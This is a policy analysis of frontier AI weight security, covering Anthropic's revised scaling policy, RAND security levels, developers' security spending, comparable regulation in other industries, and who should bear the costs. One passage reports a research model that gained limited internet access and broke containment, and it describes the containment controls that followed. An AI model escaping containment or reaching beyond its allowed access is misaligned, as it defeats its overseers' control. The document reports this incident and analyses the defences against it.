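The company policy in the last row closely matches the model. In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable AI model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so it would lose little ground by delaying. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, so delaying would only bring Anthropic up to their standard. Anthropic makes no firm commitment for when close rivals have weak protection. *R* is largest in that situation, which is probably the one Anthropic is in.

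Under a further clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any single protection a competitor adopts that is clearly better and that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less, though it will not necessarily delay anything. This gives every company a reason to wait for someone else to go first, but it would also spread a good measure quickly once one company adopted it.

The change began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A finding of this kind would have required protection against states under the old policy, but under the new one it leads to a recommendation that Anthropic and its competitors do not yet meet. The comparison is not exact, because the 2025 threshold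 was worded differently.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) explains the change by saying that it managed ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost but might find the higher levels impossible without collective action. It had partly expected this, but when it wrote the first policy in 2023, it hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models became that capable. It says that federal policy turned toward competitiveness and growth instead, and that unclear results from tests of dangerous abilities made it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic adds that it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but preferred to admit the difficulty.

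Anthropic supports the point about impossibility with RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. That judgment helps less than it seems to, because the requirement Anthropic dropped was for protection against state-level attackers, which it now equates roughly with SL4, one level lower. Version 2.2 also described its safeguards as achievable with enough investment and advance planning. The argument from competition is stronger. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful may set the pace.

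Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects Anthropic or any other frontier developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects that a company would act on an obviously dangerous model that stayed technically below the threshold. He argues that companies should keep their commitments even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why it doesn't. He would let companies loosen a policy on good evidence, but he would require much stronger evidence than they do. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made seemingly good release decisions so far.

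Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the laboratories say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

Neither the critics nor the company seems to expect a voluntary promise to hold once it becomes expensive. They disagree about whether the company could have afforded to keep its promise, and an outsider cannot settle that without knowing *L*.

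### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers have made their promises conditional in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required security controls before the company released a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but did not tie them to a RAND level. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the next category up, "Critical", and said it would halt development until it had. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that it publicly acknowledged the change.

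In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, well above the SL2 it planned for models that could help cause mass casualties. But it addressed such measures to the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other organizations adopted them too.

Three competitors, each writing its own policy, arrived at nearly the same exception, which is fairly good evidence that racing affects what they are willing to promise. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because a company loses nothing by including such a clause and would find it useful whatever its real reasons for holding back.

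*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) later added safety cases to OpenAI's procedures. These are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These rules govern process, so a company can follow them faithfully and still decide that SL3 is good enough.

### Where the companies stand

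The *Financial Times* report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 appeared on December 4, 2026, and cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to the Reuters text carried in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* that neither fully meets SL3.

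Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating. An outsider sees job advertisements, published policies and what former employees say, and can easily miss a good defense or a bad gap, so the rating could be too low or too high.

The objection does little to weaken the larger claim that neither company could stop a capable state. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new hacking methods as outside the scope of the company's safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for its most capable models. That is enough to conclude, without relying on anonymous sources, that the leading companies are below SL4.

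The two scales differ on insiders, which may also explain how a company can meet its own standard and still fall just short of RAND's. SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with real access to the system, but ASL-3 excludes employees who have access to the weights.

The Reuters story also relays a *New York Times* report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not confirm this either. If it is true, government-style protection may reduce the chance of theft by less than 10 percentage points, especially as attackers get better tools. If the reduction were 5 points, the two dividing lines in the illustration would double to $60 billion and $160 billion, and fewer companies would act alone or welcome a rule.

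### Evidence that developers will pay

The companies have nevertheless done more than their written commitments require, and some of this work has delayed research and product development. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team began an effort in April 2026 that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Nobody could return to earlier work until their team had met strict criteria, which most teams did by early summer. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

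No law required the developer to make this effort. It says its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. That reason fits the theoretical model well, because both the chance of theft and the loss from it had risen.

The amounts are small compared with the price of SL5, though. At the median salary in Anthropic's visa filings, 150 engineers cost about $12 million for three months. The delayed features presumably cost far more, but the delay lasted only a quarter, while the restrictions of the SL5 Standard would last as long as the threat. The effort shows that a developer will accept a short, intense interruption to fix known weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that one will accept slower research year after year.

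Anthropic has also started to measure how much extreme security would slow its research. For one of what it calls the moonshot projects among its public security goals, it built prototypes of its main research workflows under such security and ran real workloads in them. It has not published the result, which would be more useful than any estimate now available. The project mostly excluded physical security. Anthropic plans to put some systems that run trained models into isolated environments soon, and it has begun to put other controls from the project into everyday use.

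The same project shows the limits of good intentions. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the deadline for its first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could improve ordinary security first. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements in its broader program by July 2027. Fixing common weaknesses first is probably right. RAND's experts would mostly agree, and an attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no need to exploit radio emissions. But this order leaves the protections against states until last, even at a company that takes them seriously.

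OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. OpenAI uses its strongest models to continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

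The pause delayed OpenAI by 11 days, or about a third of a month, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 months a year that strict security might take. It also led to a lasting change that the SL5 Standard would require anyway. This is the best evidence that a leading developer will accept a delay without being legally required to. But the company was responding to its own model getting out rather than to espionage.

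A developer has a much stronger private reason to contain its models than to stop states from stealing them. When a model breaks containment, the developer finds out, the public may find out, and everyone knows whose model it was. A theft of the weights may never be discovered, and any harm the stolen copy does may never be traced to the company that lost it. Some defenses work against both dangers. Blocking outgoing traffic hinders a thief as well as an escaping model, so a developer worried about escape may pay for part of the defense against theft, but that worry will not lead it to pay for vetting, shielded walls or guards.

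EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. These delays again show a willingness to lose time, but they are little evidence of willingness to do so to prevent theft, since a later training run does nothing to protect existing weights.

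Other signs of commitment are cheaper. In 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board. He knows what a state can do and may well persuade colleagues to take it seriously, but a board seat costs almost nothing compared with a shielded data center. Having staff contribute to the SL5 Standard, as some AI companies do, is also cheap. It gives the companies an early look at the rules and some influence over them, and they have not promised to follow the final version.

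### Reading the record

The leading companies' conduct fits the middle row of the table better than the others. If they were in the third row, they would be well on the way to SL4 by now. If they were in the first, they would probably resist common rules, but Anthropic, at least, asks for them. In August 2026, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" of AI development across the industry. Verification matters because a company could gain so much by cheating. Anthropic's proposal for government rules, published in June, would count the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026).

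But a company risks little by asking for a rule when none is expected. A company in the first row could make the same request to improve its reputation, and would change its mind only when a legislature was about to agree. I would give more weight to how companies behave once a specific and expensive requirement is under consideration.

Racing is not the only possible explanation for the record. Nobody can buy a complete SL5 training site today, because the chips do not exist and the standard is a draft, so a company that has not adopted SL5 may be waiting until it can. This explanation is reasonable for SL5 and weaker for SL4, and it does not account for the gap below SL3.

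It also does not cover purchases that a company has to make years ahead. In October 2026 Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centers, because it was starting to build more of its own. Shielding for data centers and security features in future chips cost money now and bring in no customers. Ordering them without a legal requirement would be stronger evidence that companies will adopt this security unprompted than anything in their written policies.

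## What happens when security is required by law

A rule that applied to every developer would suit one that wants strong security but cannot afford to be the only one paying for it. Whether such a rule works depends on who writes it, who checks that companies obey, and what happens to those that don't. The United States has tried many versions in other industries, with mixed results.

### Security rules in other industries

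The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that require American organizations to protect nuclear plants, medical records, classified documents and other sensitive things. It gives the number of rule sets as seven but lists eight.

| What the rules protect | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Main penalty | What went wrong |
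|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Department of Homeland Security | Its inspectors, who review each site's plan | Fines, after a chance to fix the problem | Cybersecurity guidance stayed unrevised for over ten years; the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| The power grid (NERC standards) | An industry body, with federal approval | The industry body and a federal regulator | Fines, since 2005 | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
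| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its inspectors | Fines, loss of license | The study reports no major failure |
| Classified information at contractors (NISP) | Federal government | DCSA | Loss of clearance, prison for deliberate leaks | High barriers for small firms |
| Sensitive unclassified defense data (DFARS) | Defense Department | At first, the contractors themselves | Loss of contracts | Audits found basic protections missing |
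| Cloud services for federal agencies (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration | Accredited private assessors | Loss of authorization | Delays led some agencies to use unapproved services |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services | Its investigators, through random audits and after breaches | Fines, public listing, prison in the worst cases | Too few investigators |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | An industry council | Private auditors and automated scans | Loss of certification | Some scanners missed known flaws |

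The most common failure of security laws is too little checking. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, and at one point the health department had 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000. In the early years, the department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

A regulator could avoid this problem because there are so few frontier developers. Sixty inspectors would be enough to place ten full time at each of six companies. But they would be hard to recruit, since each would have to judge whether a design could stop a foreign intelligence service. Poor checks can also lead people to believe a company is secure when it isn't. Some of the scanners used to check payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

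The history of the power grid shows how long voluntary standards can last. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to write reliability standards but gave it no power to enforce them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. A theft of model weights, unlike a blackout, may stay secret, so a similar public demand for enforcement may never arise.

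Regulators also have to choose how specific to be. A prescriptive standard specifies what a company must install, while an outcome-based one specifies a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees thought such rules were too rigid. A fence requirement, for example, makes little sense for a university laboratory on an open campus. Outcome-based rules avoid this problem, but the company has to write a convincing security plan and the inspector has to be able to judge it. Most of the regulators in the study combine the two approaches.

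Regulators usually give a company a deadline to fix a violation, and they rarely impose fines or revoke a license unless the violation is serious or repeated. This seems sensible for a missing document, but it is riskier when the violation leaves model weights exposed, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which rules produce the best security, because organizations publish little about how well their defenses work. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes companies comply than about whether compliance would stop a capable attacker.

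### The Pentagon's rules for contractors

The Defense Department's attempt to protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, shows how hard it is to enforce a security rule. Contractors that handle this information must follow 110 requirements in NIST publication SP 800-171. For years the department let them vouch for their own compliance.

In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently follow the requirements. They fell short on basic measures that a company needs even against ordinary criminals. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others managed known software flaws badly or left sensitive files poorly protected.

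Some contractors may have misunderstood the rules, but they also had little reason to spend money on requirements that nobody checked. Suppose compliance costs a firm $200,000, and the firm would lose $2 million in business if the department caught it breaking the rules. Compliance saves the firm money only if the chance of getting caught is above 10 percent. That chance was presumably much lower under self-attestation.

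The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began developing in 2019. CMMC has three levels, and the more sensitive contracts at Level 2 require certification by an outside assessor every three years. The department's final rule of October 2024 gives these cost estimates per company, rounded here:

| Level | Who checks | Small company | Larger company |
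|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, basic contract information | The company, every year | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Level 2, self-assessed | The company, every three years | $37,000 | $49,000 |
| Level 2, certified | An outside assessor, every three years | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3, the most sensitive programs | Government assessors | $2.7 million to set up, plus $490,000 in recurring costs | $21.1 million to set up, plus $4.1 million in recurring costs |

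The figures for Levels 1 and 2 cover only the assessment and its paperwork. The department left out the cost of the protections because contractors were already supposed to have them. A firm that had falsely claimed to have them would pay much more. The Level 3 figures include new protections meant to stop advanced attackers such as state-backed hacking groups. For a larger company, these protections cost well over a hundred times as much as a Level 2 certification. An audit would likewise cost an AI developer much less than the security it checks.

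The Level 2 figures also show why small firms complained. A certified firm with 20 employees would pay about $35,000 a year, or $1,750 per employee. One with 2,000 employees would pay about $39,000, or about $20 per employee.

Self-assessments began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and a second phase requiring outside certification was due to start on November 10, 2026. The Department of Defense suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026. Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government certification from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity. The department cited Small Business Administration data to argue that compliance costs had driven small firms out of defense work.

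The Pentagon's cyber audit rule had also run into a shortage of assessors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, says that more than 100,000 companies need an audit and that there are roughly 100 accredited assessors. On a three-year cycle, each assessor would have to finish about 333 audits a year, or more than one every working day.

Contractors must still follow the NIST requirements, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026). For now, the Defense Department relies on self-assessments and some checks by its own staff, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's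 reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems.

Two industry surveys from August suggest that self-assessment is still unreliable. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that contractors had become more confident about their compliance but less able to demonstrate it. Both surveys came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, so they may exaggerate the gap.

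For AI, a regulator would need only a few audits a year, but assessors would still be scarce because hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies can imitate the attackers that SL4 is supposed to stop. The burden would fall on fewer small firms, because few of them train frontier models.

The reversal itself may matter most to a developer planning ahead. It came four months before the deadline, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes it as a surprise after years of rulemaking. A company that must order shielding and secure chips years in advance has a good reason to wait if it thinks the government may well drop the mandate. Even so, most defense firms that responded to a survey by the security firm Redspin were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

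### Four models for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to sketch four ways of governing security at AI developers.

| Model | Legal basis | What a developer must do | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | A new act of Congress | Register models, submit a security plan, accept inspections and government attack tests | About SL3 to SL4 for the most powerful models |
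| Authorization for federal use | Procurement rules | Pass an outside audit before agencies may use its models | SL1 to SL5, depending on the use |
| Industry certification | Membership of a consortium | Follow the members' standards and pass an outside audit | None fixed |
| Assisted self-regulation | None | Nothing, but the government offers help | The developer chooses |

Under the first model, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power used in training. In the study's example, the strictest tier starts at 10²⁶ operations. Developers in that tier would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a quarterly report on security risks. Teams from the NSA or the federal cybersecurity agency CISA would try to break in, and employees could report violations confidentially.

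A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, for example 90 days if it is moderate or 30 days if it is critical. If it missed the deadline on a critical problem, the fine would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent.

These fines may be too small. For the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, they would reach their $1 billion cap after about 200 days. In the earlier example of a theft that would cost the developer $20 billion, strict security cost $1 billion a year more than it saved. Even if the regulator imposed a $1 billion fine every year, it would only just offset that difference. The regulator's power to halt training is a much stronger threat, because a developer that has to stop for two months loses about two months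 of its lead.

The second model would extend FedRAMP, the approval program for cloud services, to AI developers. An AI system that handles personnel records would need security up to SL3. One that handles law enforcement data would need SL4, and one that analyzes Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. This is the only one of the four models that would require SL5, and it could start without a new law. But a developer could avoid the expensive tiers by turning down the government's most sensitive work.

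The requirement would also go further than current practice. Developers now offer models to agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of government controls to the systems where they build those models. Because the proposed tiers cover tampering during development, running a finished model at a secure site would not be enough. The developer would also have to protect training, which costs far more.

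An industry consortium could probably write more practical standards, since its members know how their systems work. It could also update them faster. But members can leave. Mitch and colleagues expect it to set fairly lenient requirements to attract members, and its main sanctions would be to withdraw a certificate and publicize the reason. A consortium therefore seems better suited to raising careless companies to SL3 than to making careful ones spend billions of dollars on SL4.

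Under the fourth model, the government would share intelligence with developers, test their defenses and help vet their staff, but developers would decide what to do with this support. One interviewee complained that government information is sometimes irrelevant or unusable. A single federal contact for AI companies might help, since the number of agencies involved already causes confusion.

All four models need technical standards, and important ones are missing. The study compared 126 security measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. It found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, maintaining four independent layers of defense, and limiting outgoing data. So Congress could not require developers to follow an existing standard and expect them to reach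 SL4.

### What binds frontier developers now

No law or agreement in force in December 2026 clearly requires SL4. The closest thing to a direct duty in the United States is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026 and effective January 1, 2027. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says the act requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of the weights, tampering and unauthorized access. As described, this duty does not specify how strong an attacker the safeguards must stop, so a developer at SL3, or even SL2, could argue that it complies.

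California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than strong security costs. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Both laws let developers choose their own security level, so a developer can comply with weak security if its framework promises nothing stronger.

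The European Union's AI Act goes further, at least in its wording. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how they can show compliance. Companies that sign it set a security goal that covers insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers they expect, which is roughly SL3. A signatory would have to aim for SL4 only if it expected attacks from state agencies, though a frontier developer could hardly deny that these agencies are interested in its models. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, this would be $1.5 billion, more than under the RAND study's example.

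Congress has not passed a comparable law. Instead, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what minimum to check against.

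Hiring an auditor is still better than self-attestation, but how much it improves security depends on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own policy, they could approve a company whose policy excludes attacks by states and by employees with access to the weights, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does.

A separate federal framework, which follows from an executive order of June 2026, is even harder to assess. The administration had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders could not tell what level of security it required, if any, or even which models it covered.

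| Instrument | Status | Security level implied | Reaches SL4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Binding from January 2027 | None specified | Not clearly |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Whatever the developer publishes | Only if the developer chooses it |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Whatever the developer publishes | Only if the developer chooses it |
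| EU AI Act and code of practice | The act is binding, the code voluntary | About SL3 | Only if the developer plans for state attackers |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | None announced | No |

American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) found that no federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people with access to AI data centers, apart from the FedRAMP rules for federal systems. The government's July 2025 AI plan called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but by June 2026 nobody had produced them.

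OpenAI wants Congress to build on the three state laws. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly outside audits and duties to protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. A federal law would then override state laws on the same risks, which would spare developers from following several sets of rules. But if Congress copied a general duty to have safeguards, no state could later require SL4.

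### Would a mandate freeze outdated methods?

Critics of mandates can point to several rules that became outdated. Some chemical plants found that Homeland Security's decade-old cybersecurity guidance no longer applied to them. The Pentagon still holds contractors to the second revision of SP 800-171, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Rules for AI developers could become outdated sooner, because AI hardware and software change much faster than chemical plants do.

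The usual way to keep security rules from becoming outdated is to require an outcome rather than specific measures. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a duty to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights. However, developers cannot easily prove that they have complied with such a rule. Regular attack tests by the NSA would help, though passing a test shows only that one team failed to get in. A sensible law might therefore prescribe the measures that change slowly, such as shielding and two-person access, and set outcome-based requirements for software.

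The rule for which developers to cover can become outdated too. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ two years from now. It would be just as dangerous if stolen, but it would fall below the strictest tier in the study's example. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly or test what models can do instead.

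NIST is trying to write AI standards faster by publishing very early drafts for comment. But an early standard may fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it works.

### Would it favor the largest companies?

Under CMMC, even an audit can be a heavy expense for a small firm, and strong AI security has much larger fixed costs. In the earlier estimate for a large training site, guards and software assurance cost $250 million to $1.1 billion over five years. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that is at most 0.4 percent of revenue a year. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would pay 2.5 to 11 percent for the same protection.

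The standard reply is to exempt smaller developers. The strictest tier would not affect a typical start-up, because a training run at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million if a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The exemption protects most of the industry, but not the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they have to cross the threshold before they earn much. OpenAI itself warns against a framework that would lock "today's industry structure into law".

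Flexible rules only partly solve the problem, because they let a small company choose cheaper measures but also require it to assess its own risks and defend its plan to a regulator. Small health care providers found this difficult under HIPAA because they lacked the expertise. Defense contractors and universities face similar problems with CMMC. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, the university technology association, asked for both more flexible requirements and more access to the Pentagon's compliance experts.

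A smaller developer could also share the cost of guards and software assurance by renting space in a secure data center used by several companies, much as small firms now rent computing from cloud providers. The developers would have to trust the operator and the isolation between their systems, but this seems a better way to protect competition than leaving the weights of a capable model exposed.

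### Would it push work abroad?

Some defense contractors responded to security rules by giving up defense work. A frontier developer can't avoid a mandate as easily, because the law could cover any company that offers powerful models to American customers, wherever it trains them. The EU already takes this approach. Moving abroad would also mean finding power, replacing huge data centers and persuading staff to relocate, and US export controls limit where the best chips can go.

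A foreign site may also be more dangerous. According to the American Security Project, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data center facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026. No US law defines what the government owes to privately owned AI sites abroad. A developer that moved abroad to save 6 to 23 percent on the price of a site might have to pay for different protections there.

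But a US mandate could help foreign developers it doesn't cover by slowing their American rivals. A law could reduce this effect by covering only the most sensitive unreleased models. It could also follow the SL5 Task Force's approach of preparing secure sites first and imposing the daily restrictions later, though delaying them would leave the model weights exposed for longer.

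## Who should pay

A developer that pays for strict security may not bear the whole cost, because it can raise its prices, deduct the expense from its taxable profit or recover it through a government contract. Arguments about who should pay usually rest on one of three principles, which would divide the cost differently among developers, their customers and taxpayers.

### Three principles

One principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it, as a factory pays to clean up its smoke. The developer would pay for all of its security, recovering part of the cost through higher prices, and taxpayers would pay nothing directly. The developer would then have to consider that cost when deciding whether to train a dangerous model and how many copies to keep. The usual objection is that the developer is the victim of a foreign state's theft. But the foreign state can't be made to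 pay, and banks pay for their own vaults even though they are also the victims of theft.

Another principle is that whoever benefits should pay. If a theft would mostly harm outsiders, taxpayers would pay most of the cost. Customers would pay little for protection against theft, which doesn't affect the model they rent, but more for protection against sabotage, which could. The benefits are hard to measure, and a developer would have a reason to exaggerate the harm its model could do when asking for public money and to understate it when it wants to release the model.

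Lawyers and economists also argue that the cost should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. A developer decides how many people can reach the weights, so it should pay for controlling their access. If somebody else paid, it would have little reason to choose a layout that costs less to secure. An intelligence agency that already watches foreign hackers can warn a developer at little extra cost, so taxpayers would pay for the warnings. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* comes close to this principle by asking governments to require developers, the companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users each to secure the systems they control.

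The US government has faced similar bills before and settled them in different ways.

| Case | Amount | Who paid first | Who finally bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors protecting secrets | $1.49 billion in fiscal 2017 | Contractors | Mostly taxpayers, through contract prices |
| Security at nuclear plants | $14.4 billion from 2006 to 2017, in 2017 dollars | Plant owners | Owners in competitive markets, probably customers elsewhere |
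| Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment | $4.98 billion in approved costs | A federal fund, at first only in part | Mostly taxpayers |
| Secure chip production at Intel | $3.2 billion | Taxpayers | Partly Intel's other shareholders |

### Defense contractors pass the cost on

Security officers and alarms serve many contracts at once, so a defense contractor pools their cost as overhead and charges each contract a share. If a firm spends $10 million a year on security and $200 million on the wages of people who work directly on contracts, it charges each contract five cents for every dollar of those wages. A contract with $40 million in wages is therefore charged $2 million for security.

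If the contract reimburses costs, the government pays that amount. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 42.7*, the firm bills at an estimated rate and corrects it once there is a final rate. On a fixed-price contract, the firm has to include the cost of security in its bid. If the government changes the security requirements after signing, the regulation's *52.204-2 Security Requirements* (2021) entitles the firm to an adjustment when its costs rise, and the government to one when they fall.

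That clause covers classified contracts. Contractors appear to have less protection under the Pentagon's rules for sensitive unclassified data. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025), companies that neglected those rules may not charge the department for catching up, because the rules have been mandatory since at least December 2017.

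Taxpayers probably bore most of contractors' $1.49 billion in security costs in 2017, though it is unclear how much the contractors recovered. A contractor whose customer reimburses it has little reason to skimp on security or to look for a cheaper way to provide it. Security costs are also included in the prices of many separate contracts, so the Defense Department had to survey contractors to find the total.

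This arrangement would do little for a frontier developer that sells mainly to private customers. If government contracts made up 4 percent of its revenue, they would cover only $120 million of a $3 billion security bill.

### Nuclear plants that paid for their own guards

After September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered stronger defenses at nuclear plants, and the owners paid for barriers, detection equipment and more guards. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the industry put the cost by early 2006 at over $1.2 billion for 65 sites, or about $18 million a site. Doug Walters of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, later gave figures of $2 billion and about 5,000 additional officers.

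*Security Investments Workshop* (Perkins, 2019) gives the association's yearly figures for all security spending, in 2017 dollars. The total rose from $831 million in 2006 to $1.74 billion in 2010, then fell to $1.15 billion by 2017. The peak came mostly from capital spending on construction and equipment, which reached $787 million in 2010 and dropped to $118 million four years later. Operating costs stayed above $900 million a year from 2009 on. Security made up 4.3 percent of the cost of generating power.

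An AI developer can likewise expect to keep paying guards long after it has paid for the walls. But the guards may cost less than in the earlier data center estimate, which used $1 million for a guard post. A post at a nuclear plant cost about $360,000, apparently per year.

Where state regulators set electricity prices to cover a plant's costs, customers probably paid for the guards. But according to Time's *Are These Towers Safe?*, most plants had to compete with other producers by 2005. Their owners could not simply raise prices to pay for guards, so they had a strong reason to argue about how large an attack they had to stop.

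Federal rules do not require nuclear reactor owners to defend against the largest attacks. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts them from protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Officials told GAO that the rule originally addressed the possibility of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. In 2003 the NRC set its standard at what it called the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

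What counts as reasonable was open to dispute. The industry objected to several weapons in the NRC staff's draft, arguing that defending against them would cost too much or that only an enemy state would use them. The staff dropped some of them. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff considered plausible, without stating any criteria. NRC officials said the staff made its changes because of further analysis, not the industry's objections, but GAO thought the process created an appearance of industry influence.

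Plant owners also had a reason to prefer easier tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, linked the owners' lobbying to competition from cheap natural gas in *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11* (2016). Before 2001, mock attackers simulated a meltdown at 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested, according to the Union's Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Congress made federal tests compulsory in 2005, and in recent years only 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed. In April 2026 the commissioners decided to replace these tests by 2028 with exercises that the plants run themselves while the NRC observes. Lyman blames pressure from owners and the Trump administration for the change.

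Time reported that a bill in Congress to have a federal force guard nuclear plants failed after the NRC and the industry argued that guards and plant operators would no longer cooperate closely.

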